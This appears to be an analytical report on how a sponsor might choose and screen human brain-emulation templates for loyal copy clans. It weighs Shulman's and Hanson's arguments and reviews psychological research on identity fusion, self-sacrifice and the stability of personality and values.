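# Choosing and screening templates for loyal emulation copy clans

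## What a template is, and why a sponsor would want a loyal one

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making a mind in software. Researchers would record the structure and activity of one person's brain in very fine detail, build a computer model from the record, and run it. If the model were accurate enough, it would think and act as that person would. Such a model is called an emulation, and the person whose brain it reproduces is its template.

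An emulation is a file, so whoever holds it can copy it. A saved state is a stored snapshot of an emulation at one moment. If someone starts the same saved state a thousand times, the thousand emulations begin with the same memories, skills and loyalties, then diverge. All the emulations that come from one template make up a copy clan. Some might run for years, while others would be short-lived copies, started for a single task and ended when it is over.

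The sponsor is the person, company, state or movement that pays for the emulation, chooses whose brain to use as the template, and then relies on the copies. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has written about emulations since the early 1990s, expected companies to be the first sponsors. In *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over* (2000), he reasoned that emulations would undercut human wages well before most individuals could afford a non-destructive brain scan.

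*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. The distinction matters to a sponsor who wants loyalty, because loyalty counts mostly in situations that no diary covers. It also rules out some projects with similar-sounding names. The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026 is an AI model that its makers plan to train on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, so it would not be a copy of any one of them (The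 Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026).

In September 2026 a team from Google and the HHMI Janelia research campus published a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date, and it covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Nobody has emulated even the fly, because the map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Zanichelli and colleagues also found no method that had captured every spike of every neuron in any animal's brain.

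### Shulman's case for copies that accept their own ending

The argument that a sponsor should want devoted copies, and not just skilled ones, goes back to a short paper by Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, asked what would happen if related emulations were willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The paper calls such a group a superorganism, by analogy with ant colonies, and claims that it would outproduce any group of emulations who each cared mainly about themselves.

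The simplest gain comes from avoiding fatigue. People work far better at some hours than at others, and not at all while asleep. A sponsor could save an emulation's state at regular intervals, find the snapshot in which it was at its best, and start a copy from that snapshot for each short job. When the job was over, the copy would end and the same hardware would run a fresh one, equally rested. For a longer job, the emulation would first learn what the job required, and the sponsor would then take a new snapshot. As a hypothetical example, a worker who works 16 hours a day and averages half their peak hourly output produces the equivalent of eight peak hours a day. Running copies of the best hour back to back on the same hardware would produce 24, three times as much. Shulman speaks of a severalfold gain for tasks that take under an hour.

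Using a copy clan means ending a very large number of copies, so their motives matter to the sponsor. A self-concerned copy would rather escape than finish the job and stop, while a copy that sees itself as a member of a superorganism would accept being replaced.

Shulman thought that using copies for experiments might matter more. A sponsor could put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of training, keep the best performers, end the rest and start the next round from the winners. It could also alter the software to mimic drugs or brain surgery, knowing that most alterations would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill but a few might help. Some of the methods it discovered would work only on the mind it had tested them on. So a clan that had been through many rounds would keep pulling further ahead of newcomers, and the choice of the original template would become harder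 to reverse.

The rest of the case is about coordination. Copies of one saved state start with the same motives, which the sponsor can study. If each copy agrees to end after a limited time and be replaced by a fresh one (a reset), its values have little time to drift. The sponsor can then have any number of workers who can trust one another even where no court can enforce their agreements. Shulman gives the example of piracy. A firm that has spent heavily on improving an emulation will lose its investment if copies multiply unchecked and drive their own wages down to the cost of hardware. A clan with stable shared values could refrain from copying itself too much. Such values would also let a government staff its police and army from one saved state, with consequences that Shulman finds alarming.

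The paper does not depend on a single explanation of why someone would agree to be ended. Some people hold that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, so losing a copy made this morning is no worse than forgetting a day. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer said that the person dies. The survey offers only modest support, because it records opinions about a thought experiment, and the question concerned a person's successor rather than a copy running alongside the original. Other people might think the ending was a real death and accept it anyway, as a soldier might for her country, provided other copies took up their commitments. The paper concludes that the best candidates would probably combine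 productivity, views about personal identity, and values.

There is also an argument that a template need not start out devoted. Suppose A will become two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. A then has a selfish reason to want B and C to care equally about each other, and so would want any training that made them do so.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, accepted that creatures with shared values can coordinate better. He disagreed with Shulman about how much better, with what drawbacks, and whether ordinary institutions could achieve the same coordination with fewer drawbacks.

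Property rights, contracts and trade already make people accept hard outcomes without devotion. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them, yet they mostly left the system of land ownership intact. Emulations could also agree to the terms of their lives before they existed, because the template or an earlier copy would consent to a deal under which the new copy starts with certain resources and ends when it can no longer pay to run. Some people would accept such a deal more peacefully than others, so employers would favour them as templates. Hanson thought this required much less selection than a search for people loyal to a superorganism. Even a harmonious clan would still need property rights to protect it against theft and enslavement by other clans, and extending that protection to dealings within the clan would take little extra effort.

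Sharing values, on the other hand, seemed to Hanson to take a lot of resources. He suspected Shulman of picturing a mind's values as a small file that one could install in every part of a large system with no extra effort. But values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. Parts of a system that adapt to different local conditions may develop different values, and finding and removing those differences could take a great deal of work. Living things and human organisations are consistent with this, since there is a good deal of shared purpose within a single brain or a small team, and much less within a species or a nation. Even parts with identical values can coordinate poorly. And if more sharing did turn out to be worth the effort, that would support somewhat larger units than today's, but not a single unit that runs everything.

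Two further objections bear on the choice of a template. First, copies cannot specialise if a sponsor allows only brief copies of one central version. If one emulation spends a year in accounting and another spends it in surgery, there may be no way to merge what they learned into one mind. The version that is best on average may be worse at every task than the best emulation for that task. Second, genetic and cultural evolution have already shaped people to fit into strongly loyal teams, and Hanson expected that pushing them further towards devotion would weaken them in some other way, for instance by reducing their mental agility.

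Hanson added a concession to the post, saying that training will have an efficient scale at which all the workers who do a given range of tasks are copies of one intensely trained emulation. He said these copies will find it easier to agree on values. Such a group is already a copy clan, though an employer picked it for skill.

### Ordinary workers, and guards

Five years later, Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016; "em" is short for emulation) described an economy in which short-lived copies do most of the work, cutting costs by a factor of two or three. These copies regard their ending as something they will not remember rather than as a death, so the book does not present them as martyrs. Shulman and Hanson therefore agree about most of the gain from fatigue-free copies, but differ on whether the copies need to be devoted to anything to provide it. For routine labour, devotion seems unnecessary,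 because an employer can check the work and loses only an hour of computing time if a copy balks at its ending. The relaxed view of identity that makes the arrangement tolerable is only one of Shulman's three ingredients, and someone can hold it without caring about the employer at all.

Contracts still affect the choice of template. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, predicted that cheap copying would favour minds that value life even when it is hard or short. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on advanced AI, summarises a bleaker version in which copied workers are much like slaves, perhaps selected for liking it. A labour market, though, selects for workers who accept their conditions, because employers don't need workers who would die for the firm.

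The objection about specialisation also matters for ordinary work, because ordinary work is so varied. Shulman's method of taking new snapshots after training partly answers it, since a clan could keep one saved state for accounting and another for surgery. But each extra saved state has its own history, so its values may differ. A sponsor with many kinds of job would probably do better with several templates, each chosen for skill and bound by contract.

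A contract may not be enough to keep guards, auditors and soldiers loyal. It deters a self-interested person from betrayal only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, or *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* is what the traitor then loses, and *G* is what the betrayal brings. For a short-lived copy on guard duty that will end in an hour whatever happens, *F* is close to zero. If the copy fears ending, an enemy can offer what it wants most, to keep running, for the price of a rented computer. A self-interested short-lived copy may therefore be very cheap to bribe. Copies who do not mind ending would be immune to this bribe, but their view of identity gives them no reason to refuse a different one.

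Hanson has a partial answer. In *The Age of Em*, the whole clan is a unit of liability, so the sponsor could fine the guard's surviving relatives. This restores *F*, but only for a copy that cares about its relatives, so the contract still depends on a form of loyalty. It also assumes that someone will be left to collect the fine, and a successful coup removes the enforcer. The whole appeal to property rights has the same problem, because someone has to police them. Shulman remarked that rules on emulations might be hard to enforce without emulation police, who might themselves have to be superorganisms to keep their values stable.

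Auditors fall somewhere in between. Hanson describes police copies that study private information, report only violations of the law, and then end. Confinement replaces trust here, because a copy that can send out only a short report cannot sell what it has seen. It can still lie in the report. A sponsor therefore needs auditors only to report honestly, but needs much more from soldiers, who have to act in the open and with weapons.

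Hanson's other objections have less force for guards than for the general workforce. Guarding is a narrow task, so using a single central version loses little. On Hanson's own account, strong loyalty already works in groups about the size of a guard unit, though an entire army or civil service is larger than that. The worry that devotion makes minds less agile is harder to dismiss, because a dull guard is easy to trick. But it applies to pushing minds in general towards devotion, and a sponsor can instead pick one person out of millions who is already devoted. Someone who is both devoted and quick may exist, but that depends on how the two traits go together in actual people, which an argument from evolution can't settle.

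### Loyal to what?

An emulation's willingness to sacrifice itself does not determine who benefits. Shulman's definition refers to the superorganism's shared aims without specifying them. Even identical values are not enough. A reader commenting on *Shulman On Superorgs* pointed out that if every emulation holds that the individual comes first, they share a value but gain nothing from it. Copies of an egoist, for example, would each put themselves first. The reader suggested that the arrangement would work if every copy put the group's needs, as stated by a particular chain of command, above its own life. The copies could differ about everything else.

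A sponsor's copies might be loyal to something other than a chain of command. They might be loyal to a person, such as a ruler or a founder, or to an institution or its law, as a judge or a career officer may be. They might serve a cause, and would leave the institution if it changed course. Or they might be loyal to the clan itself.

Suppose a president comes to power promising land reform, and a single clan guards the government buildings. Over the years the president quietly drops the reform, then loses an election and orders the guards to keep the winner out. Copies loyal to the president obey. Copies loyal to the constitution escort the president out and take orders from the winner. Copies loyal to land reform reject both and look for a way to install the one minister who still supports it. Copies loyal to their clan back whichever side promises them more hardware.

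Until the night of the election, all of these guards would have turned up, followed orders and stopped intruders, so the sponsor could not have told from a spotless record which kind it had. Guards loyal to the law are a failure if the sponsor is the president, but they are what the sponsor wanted if it is the republic.

Loyalty to the clan needs the closest monitoring because it is likely to appear even if no one selects for it. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. He also expects favouritism within clans to be a worse problem than family nepotism is today, and to need strong policies to limit it. This forecast draws on social science about ordinary families and firms, and there are no emulations to test it on. It is still plausible, because being copied gives an emulation a reason to favour its copies, while the other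 loyalties have to come from the template's own life or from later training.

### One choice, many copies

An emulation would probably inherit its template's motives, which helps a sponsor only if those motives were good. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel, and that it is unclear whether human motives would last in such a strange digital environment. A sponsor filling posts of high trust would therefore have to look for four things. The template would need to be committed to the right one of the four objects above, and to have little self-interest, so that neither a bribe nor the fear of being ended would pull a copy away. Its commitment would have to be stable under time, argument and odd experiences. It would also have to be competent, because even a devoted guard has to be able to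 spot an intruder.

Employers look for much the same qualities, but an employer who makes a mistake has hired only one bad employee. Hanson, quoted in Gizmodo, says the attraction of emulations is that you can train one good lawyer and have a billion of them. Copying the lawyer would also copy any hidden flaw. Suppose one candidate in a hundred would betray the sponsor under some particular pressure, and no test can tell which. A sponsor who hires a thousand different guards should expect about ten traitors, scattered among 990 colleagues who might stop them. A sponsor who makes a thousand copies of one guard also has ten traitors on average, but faces a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of a common failure, in which all thousand are traitors. Real copies would differ a little after some time apart, so the split would not be quite so clean.

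Making many copies also justifies spending more on choosing the template. A search that cost 100 million dollars would add only 100 dollars to the price of each of a million copies, so a sponsor could afford to examine a candidate for years, in far more depth than any employer examines an applicant.

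## Commitment to a cause and low self-interest

People who call someone loyal often mean both that the person cares a great deal about something and that they ask for little in return. A person can have one trait without the other. A hospice volunteer may give away most of her free time without belonging to any movement. A party official may sincerely work every weekend for the revolution while getting rivals expelled so that he can have their offices. An ordinary employer can often tolerate either of them. A sponsor that relies on a copy clan is less able to, because it will keep asking one copy to make way for another.

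Suppose a copy has run the sponsor's records office for a month. It then receives an order to hand the office to a fresh copy made from the original saved state, and to terminate itself. The copy's response depends on both its commitment to the cause and its degree of self-interest.

| Template | Likely response to the order |
|---|---|
| Committed, low self-interest | Hands over, leaves good notes, and objects only if it thinks the cause will suffer |
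| Committed, self-interested | Argues that the cause needs this particular copy in charge, and may well believe it |
| Uncommitted, low self-interest | Hands over because somebody asked, and might do the same for an intruder |
| Uncommitted, self-interested | Stalls, bargains, or looks for someone who will pay to keep it running |

The ambitious believer is probably the hardest of these to spot in advance, because his record of service looks just like the selfless believer's until someone else gets the post he wanted.

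As a rough model, a copy gives way willingly if *c* × *B* > *s* × *L*, where *c* is the weight it gives to the cause, *s* is the weight it gives to its own interests, *B* is what the cause gains from the handover, and *L* is what the copy thinks it will lose. A template with *c* = 10 and *s* = 5 would accept the same orders as one with *c* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1, because only the ratio counts. But a person with the lower numbers barely cares either way, so a bad mood or a persuasive stranger could tip the decision. A sponsor therefore needs a template with a high *c* as well as a low *s*.

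### Why someone might agree to end

Shulman lists several motives for accepting deletion, and each one works on a different part of the formula.

*L* is small for people who care about psychological continuity, because they think they would lose very little. Shulman traces this view to the philosopher Derek Parfit. A sponsor would look for someone who has held it for years and applies it to "copy-siblings", Shulman's word for copies that share an ancestor, as well as to their own future copies. A candidate's attitude to medical sedation offers a rough check. Some sedatives leave a patient awake and talking for an hour that they will never remember, and a candidate who dreads that hour may be less relaxed about deletion than their philosophy implies.

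The broad view of survival can fail because *L* grows with time. A copy that has run for only an hour loses little, but one that has run for a year, made friends and learned a trade loses a year that no other copy can replace. The view also leaves *c* unchanged, and it assumes that some other copy goes on, so it offers no comfort if the sponsor shuts down the whole clan.

Shulman's soldier accepts a real death for her country, so *L* is large, but *c* × *B* outweighs it. Shulman suggests that the soldier might be willing to die a hundred million times. Repetition may not be the difficulty, since each new copy remembers none of the earlier deaths. But soldiers normally accept a risk of death, whereas a short-lived copy faces certain death. Soldiers also expect their deaths to achieve something, and *B* is large for a copy that holds a gate during an attack but tiny for one that sorts invoices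 and then ends so that the next copy can use the hardware.

A sponsor who wanted a template with this motive would look for a person who had stayed at a dangerous post when they could have left without disgrace. It would also check that the person's commitments are ones another copy can take over. Another copy can easily take over "win the war", but perhaps not "see my daughter grow up". The motive fails if the copy decides that the cause is lost or that the sponsor has abandoned it.

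A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might endorse replacing one copy with another that will do more good. Here *s* is low because the copy gives its own survival no more weight than anyone else's. Promising signs would be donating a kidney to a stranger, or living on part of a good salary and donating the rest. An even better sign would be having dropped a favourite project when the evidence turned against it. The weakness is that consequentialists judge for themselves what does the most good. Two copies newly started from the same saved state have no grounds for disagreeing about which should continue, but after a month apart each may sincerely think its own experience is more useful. The sponsor also keeps their help only while they think its aims are good.

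A template with more than one of these motives would be safer, because a copy that came to doubt Parfit's arguments might still be willing to die for the cause.

Copying almost anyone creates a milder form of the problem with copying an egoist. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, asked whether advanced AI could let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions of years. They considered emulations as a way to transfer human goals in great detail, but saw two drawbacks: human values drift, and human goals are partly agent-relative, meaning that they refer to whoever has them. If Ana wants a forest saved, all her copies want the same thing, but if she wants to be happy, each copy wants *itself* to be happy.

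Finnveden and colleagues expect most humans always to keep some desires beyond their assigned goal, such as survival, status and sexuality. They think it may be possible to modify emulations to be more wholehearted, or to compensate with strong institutional control. Someone choosing a template should probably assume that *s* will never reach zero. The best evidence of its size would come from times when the candidate's own share was at stake, such as when they divided credit with a close collaborator or an inheritance with a sibling.

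### What psychologists have measured

Most of the relevant data come from research on identity fusion, the feeling of being one with a group. Fused people keep a strong sense of themselves as individuals, but they take what happens to the group personally. Researchers measure fusion with a picture test or a verbal test. In the picture test described in *What Sustains Wars* (2025), people see a circle for "me" and a larger circle for the group, and choose the overlap that best fits them. In the verbal test, they rate statements such as "I am one with my country".

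Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2014), in *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice*, ran seven experiments on students at a Spanish distance-learning university, whose average age was in the thirties. The students faced one of two dilemmas. In one, a runaway train would kill five Spaniards unless the student switched it onto his or her own track. In the other, the train was heading for the student, who could survive by calling over five Spaniards, who would unwittingly block it and die. About 90 percent of an initial group of 41 said that dying was the more moral choice, but among 622 others, only 31 percent chose to die in the first dilemma and 50 percent in the second. Each extra point on the fusion scale, which runs from 0 to 6, roughly doubled the odds of choosing to die.

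Their third experiment is the best direct evidence that commitment and selflessness are separate traits. The researchers used short scales to measure 85 students' devotion to saving group members and their desire for self-preservation. Fusion correlated with devotion at 0.35 and with self-preservation at 0.02. Devotion predicted who chose to die, while self-preservation did not. So the fused students seem to have wanted to live as much as everybody else (an ordinary *s* in the formula), and to have been willing to die because they cared more about the others (a higher *c*).

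With only 85 people in the sample, the true correlation between fusion and self-preservation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2. The devotion scale included the statement "I would kill to save members of my group", which is close to the outcome the scale was meant to explain. Wanting to survive is also only one part of self-interest. The experiment did not cover rank, money or credit, so it does not show whether fused people are less ambitious than others.

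In an earlier dilemma from the same research group, a Spaniard was about to jump in front of a train in a way that would kill five terrorists. Most fused participants said they would push him aside and jump themselves, although the terrorists would die either way. Their answer suggests extreme devotion, but also that they cared who performed the deed. A copy of such a person might object if a sponsor ordered it to stand back while another copy did the heroic part.

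The reasons people gave also matter. When Swann and colleagues asked students to think aloud, the strongly fused ones who chose to die talked about their distress at the group's danger. Weakly fused ones who made the same choice talked about five lives being worth more than one. In another experiment, with 1,368 students, the researchers varied the number of people at risk. They estimated that 32 percent of weakly fused people would die to spare one compatriot and 57 percent to spare five. For strongly fused people the estimates were 80 and 76 percent, which is no real difference. The strongly fused look like Shulman's soldier, the weakly fused who chose to die look like his consequentialist, and the two seem to be different people. A sponsor that screened only for fusion would miss the consequentialists and get templates who might die as readily for a small gain as for a large one.

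Time pressure widened the gap between the two groups. When students had ten seconds to answer, the estimated share choosing to die rose from 68 to 100 percent among the strongly fused and fell from 49 to 7 percent among the weakly fused. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because the analysis excluded about 150 people who answered too slowly or, in the untimed group, too fast. Including them weakened the effect slightly. If the pattern carried over to emulations, a fused copy would be most reliable in a sudden attack, while a copy that relied on moral calculation would need time to think.

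Asking people to reflect on themselves as individuals had a similar effect. It raised the rate among the strongly fused from 35 to 76 percent and lowered it among the weakly fused from 10 percent to zero. So a sponsor probably shouldn't look for people with a weak sense of self.

*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) combined 90 studies with 36,880 participants. Fusion correlated at 0.49 with willingness to fight, die or make sacrifices for the group, which is a strong relationship by the standards of social psychology. If both measures followed a bell curve, someone a sponsor picked at random from the top 1 percent on fusion would on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in declared willingness. That person would still have roughly a 7 percent chance of being below the mean.

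The effect varied a lot between studies. Over 90 percent of this variation reflected real differences rather than chance, and the single effect from the United Kingdom was only 0.17. Spain supplied 64 of the 106 effects and the United States another 21. Most studies measured fusion and willingness at the same time, so they can't show which causes which. Varmann and colleagues also compared fusion with plain group identification, the milder attachment that most people feel to their country or team. Fusion predicted extreme outcomes better than identification did in published studies but not in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals may have favoured results that supported the theory. But in studies that measured both attachments in the same people, fusion was still the better predictor. Several members of the team had helped develop fusion theory, so it is to their credit that they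 reported the result from unpublished studies.

What a person is fused with matters at least as much to a sponsor. When Swann and colleagues repeated one experiment with five foreigners on the track instead of five Spaniards, fusion with Spain did not affect participants' choices. People can also fuse with a leader, a religion or somebody else's struggle. Varmann and colleagues describe foreign fighters who felt more fused with the Kurds than with their own ethnic groups. A sponsor can therefore use the tools from this research to distinguish loyalty to a ruler, to an institution and to a cause, provided it asks about each separately.

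*The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* found that fused activists were more likely than others to say that they would die for fellow activists, and that they might turn to violence if someone forcibly dismantled their group. They were no more likely to consider violence to achieve the group's aims. The statistical tests were one-sided and the answers were hypothetical, but a sponsor that wants copies devoted to a policy should worry that it might get copies devoted to each other instead.

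### Sacred values, general readiness and twins

The anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologist Ángel Gómez and their colleagues study "devoted actors", whom *What Sustains Wars* defines as people who share cherished values with a group to which they feel viscerally united. These values are often sacred, meaning that the person refuses to trade them for money or comfort. The researchers ask people what they would give up, from material benefits to their families and their lives, and have interviewed combatants on the front lines in Iraq. A fighter at the front has already made some of these sacrifices, so his answers deserve more weight than a student's. But interviews with fighters can't show how many equally devoted people stayed at home, which a sponsor would need to know before using devotion to predict conduct.

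It is also unclear whether sacred values help predict self-sacrifice once fusion is accounted for. Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, tested the two together with moral conviction among people on both sides of the abortion debate. Only fusion predicted willingness to sacrifice oneself for the cause. Together, the predictors explained about a fifth of the variation between people. If the finding about fusion holds up, a candidate's insistence that a principle is beyond price is weak evidence that they would die for it.

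Jocelyn Bélanger's dissertation, *The Psychology of Martyrdom*, measured readiness for self-sacrifice as a general trait. Of its twelve studies, seven built and checked a scale, three looked at motives that strengthen the readiness, and two looked for ways to turn it towards peaceful ends. Bélanger and colleagues published a version of the work in 2014, with more than 2,900 participants, including a sample of terrorists. Scores were stable over time, and the research examined costly and altruistic behaviour as well as opinions. The scale could help a sponsor find people capable of great sacrifice, but it doesn't measure whether they would be loyal to the sponsor. If their readiness can be redirected towards peaceful ends, a rival may also be able to redirect it towards its own.

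Identical twins are the closest natural equivalent to copies. For *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017) telephoned 1,443 Spanish twins in middle age or later and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, whether they would give their life to save their twin. Identical twins averaged 7.91 and same-sex fraternal twins 7.44. The difference is real but small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the gap between women (8.21) and men (7.14) was larger. Identical twins were no more willing than fraternal twins to fight for their twin.

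Vázquez, Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing genes fosters identity fusion and altruism*, found a larger gap in fusion itself, with identical twins at 7.97 out of 10 and fraternal twins at 7.01. But most of the gap came from brother-sister pairs. Same-sex fraternal twins scored 7.76, almost as high as identical twins, so being alike seems to add only a little to the bond that comes from growing up together. Copies might feel much closer than twins, because they would also share every memory up to the moment of copying. In either case, a bond with another copy might help a copy accept replacement, but it would not make the clan care about its sponsor.

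Nearly all of this evidence consists of what people say they would do, but Vázquez and colleagues list some earlier findings about what people did. More fused people were more likely to give blood for fellow group members, and Libyan revolutionaries who were more fused with their battalion were more likely to fight on the front line in 2011. Blood donation is a mild sacrifice, though, and combat may have fused the Libyans rather than fusion leading them to fight. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* (2017) reports that shared pain produces fusion in groups that include veterans and martial artists. Shared pain in a candidate's past would therefore be a useful sign for a sponsor to look for, although *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (2025) reports that the effect may not last.

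No experiment has offered people a real choice between their own deletion and another copy's success, so applying these results to emulations is guesswork. It seems reasonable to guess that commitment would carry over, because an accurate emulation would keep whatever attachments the template had. It is much less certain that people who say they would die for five compatriots would also calmly accept a scheduled deletion for a minor administrative reason.

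### Alternatives to the zealot

A zealot puts a cause above their own interests and most competing obligations. Zealots are only one possible template, and the other candidates are easier to find and perhaps less frightening. Zealots also tend to demand a lot from the people around them. *Fusing concept to theory* (2025), which applies fusion research to crime, notes that highly fused people expect other members of their group to make sacrifices too, and may harm members they see as a threat to it. Guards copied from a zealot could therefore be a danger to a sponsor who falls short of the cause.

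The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2016 that sponsors would choose docility instead. At first, humans would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies would wake up in. Most people would not regard emulations as human, so Caplan expected little moral or legal protection for them. Employers' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves would then be that they can't tell how much a worker is able to produce. Copying would remove that reason, because an employer could start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved, and hold every later copy to that standard under threat of pain. Since the workers would come from brains picked for docility, as farmers breed animals, he saw little reason to fear an organised rebellion. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, and thinks the outcome would be excellent if they were not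 and horrifying if they were.

A reader, Peter McCluskey, objected that emulations may run much faster than people. If a human owner checks on the workers once a day, three or four years might pass for them between checks, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. Slavery has not usually worked well under those conditions. The owner could appoint emulations as overseers, but would then have to trust them.

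Docility is also the wrong trait for a guard, because a docile copy obeys whoever is giving the orders, including an intruder. In the table above, it is the uncommitted template with low self-interest. Threats don't solve the problem, because an intruder who controls the hardware can make the same threats. Docile templates would suit work that the sponsor can measure and that gives the worker no access to anything valuable. Caplan's method of finding a worker's best output by testing copies depends on that kind of work, and it can't be used to set a quota for refusing bribes.

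A well-paid egoist has predictable motives, but paying either the original or the copies creates problems. An egoist who doesn't identify with the copies may sell the right to make them cheaply, since someone else will bear the hardship. Every copy is then an egoist who received none of the fee. The sponsor could pay each copy instead, but a copy with a pleasant life has more to lose by ending, so high wages raise both *L* and the cost of dismissal.

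That leaves the professional bound by duty, such as a judge, a nurse or a career officer. Good professionals are committed to a role with limits, and they are used to giving way. Officers hand over at the end of a watch, and judges retire. Some professionals do much more than their contracts require. Swann and colleagues recall Liviu Librescu, a professor at Virginia Tech, who was killed in 2007 while barricading a classroom door against a gunman so that his students could escape through the window. They contrast him with Fan Meizhong, a Chinese schoolteacher who ran out of his classroom ahead of his pupils during an earthquake and later wrote that he had known he should help them. Both men were teachers, so a person's profession is a poor guide to what they will do when their life is at risk.

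Professional duty is normally only one part of a life. An officer goes home after the watch, and a judge has a pension. A copy that exists for only one shift has the duty without the rest, and it may start to wonder why it owes the sponsor anything. A sponsor could reduce this strain by letting professional copies run for years and then retire, but that would cost more and give their values time to drift. For an auditor or a judge, the advantages of a professional may justify these drawbacks. A professional is less likely than a zealot to invent a mission of their own and more likely than a docile worker to refuse an unlawful order, though a sponsor that intends to give such orders will see that as a defect.

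## Stability of mind and values

Any copy that runs for years, such as a professional copy that works until it retires, has time to change. It could break down under the strain of its new life, or it could stay healthy but come to care about something else. A sponsor would probably notice a breakdown sooner, because a guard that panics at waking up inside a computer stops doing its job and somebody investigates. A change in values is easier to miss, since a guard can keep turning up on time for years after losing its faith in the republic.

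Mental stability, for an emulation, means being able to bear isolation, unfamiliar surroundings and the knowledge of being a copy. The last has no real precedent, because the copy remembers a home, a spouse and a bank account that belong to someone else. The closest trait psychologists measure is neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, low or overwhelmed. Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, combined the long-term studies of personality published since 2005 and found that people grow emotionally steadier throughout life, by more than earlier reviews had estimated. That slightly favours an older template. But a questionnaire about ordinary worries is a weak guide to how someone would react to learning that they are an emulation. How people cope on submarines or through an Antarctic winter is a better guide, although they know that they will eventually go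 home.

Some of the strain depends on when the sponsor takes the snapshot. If it stores the emulation's state just after the scan, every copy will wake up to the same shock. If it waits until the emulation has adjusted, the copies will start out calm, but weeks or months of strange experiences may already have changed what they care about.

### What changes a person's values

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that change human values: ageing, social pressure, new information or arguments, and bodily conditions such as hunger. They think human values probably change in these ways because such changes helped our ancestors, since the aims that serve a starving person or an adolescent differ from those that serve a well-fed adult. If so, an accurate emulation would inherit the tendency for its values to change.

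Bodily condition is the easiest of the four for a sponsor to control. An emulation has no biological body, so it feels hunger, pain, illness or exhaustion only if the software produces them. The sponsor could also leave out the physical ageing of the brain, but could prevent the part of ageing that comes from having lived longer only by ending the copy.

Social pressure is harder to control. The sponsor chooses whom the copy meets, but an isolated copy may not stay sane, and one that meets only its own clan is surrounded by people who find the same things convincing. New information is the hardest to control because most jobs require it; a diplomat, for example, can't negotiate well if he hears only approved opinions.

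Software can detect and repair damage to a file, so a saved state could stay exactly the same for as long as someone maintained it. But this wouldn't stop a running copy's values from changing, because a copy that changes its mind after reading a book has suffered no error that the software could repair. Finnveden and colleagues, like Hanson, suspect that values are hard to separate from the rest of a mind, so they can't rule out that learning something will also change a copy's values.

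### How stable people are

Psychologists usually measure stability by testing the same people twice and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their place in the ranking, even if the whole group became calmer or more sociable. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) collects 3,217 such correlations from 152 studies. When the tests were 6.7 years apart, the average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. Bleidorn and colleagues, with newer data on 178,503 people, found that stability increased little after age 25. Their average for the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) was 0.61, according to Lavrijsen, Aerts and colleagues (2024), in *Becoming a "Hungry Mind"*.

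These numbers understate people's stability because questionnaires are imprecise. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) shows how to correct for this when researchers have tested people three times. If change builds up steadily, the correlation over 20 years should equal the correlation over the first ten years multiplied by the correlation over the next ten. In an American study of midlife, the ten-year correlations for neuroticism were 0.78 and 0.80, which multiply to about 0.62, but the correlation over 20 years was 0.72. Measurement error accounts for the gap, because it lowers the 20-year correlation once but the product twice. With the error removed, stability over 20 years was 0.83 for neuroticism and 0.92 for extraversion and conscientiousness.

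That implies a correlation of more than 0.99 from one year to the next. The psychologist James Conley, whose own estimate in the 1980s was 0.98, commented that the new figure was probably too high because people had answered the same questionnaire each time. The small difference becomes large over 50 years, when 0.98 a year compounds to 0.36 and 0.99 to 0.61. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019), which followed 1,795 Americans for 50 years from adolescence, found a corrected correlation of only 0.31. Teenagers change more than adults do, though, so this doesn't show how much a 40-year-old template would change. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, used Australian and German data over periods of up to 12 years and found that stability tends to peak in midlife and then decline. The studies disagree about the later years, but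 none of them supports choosing a teenager as a template.

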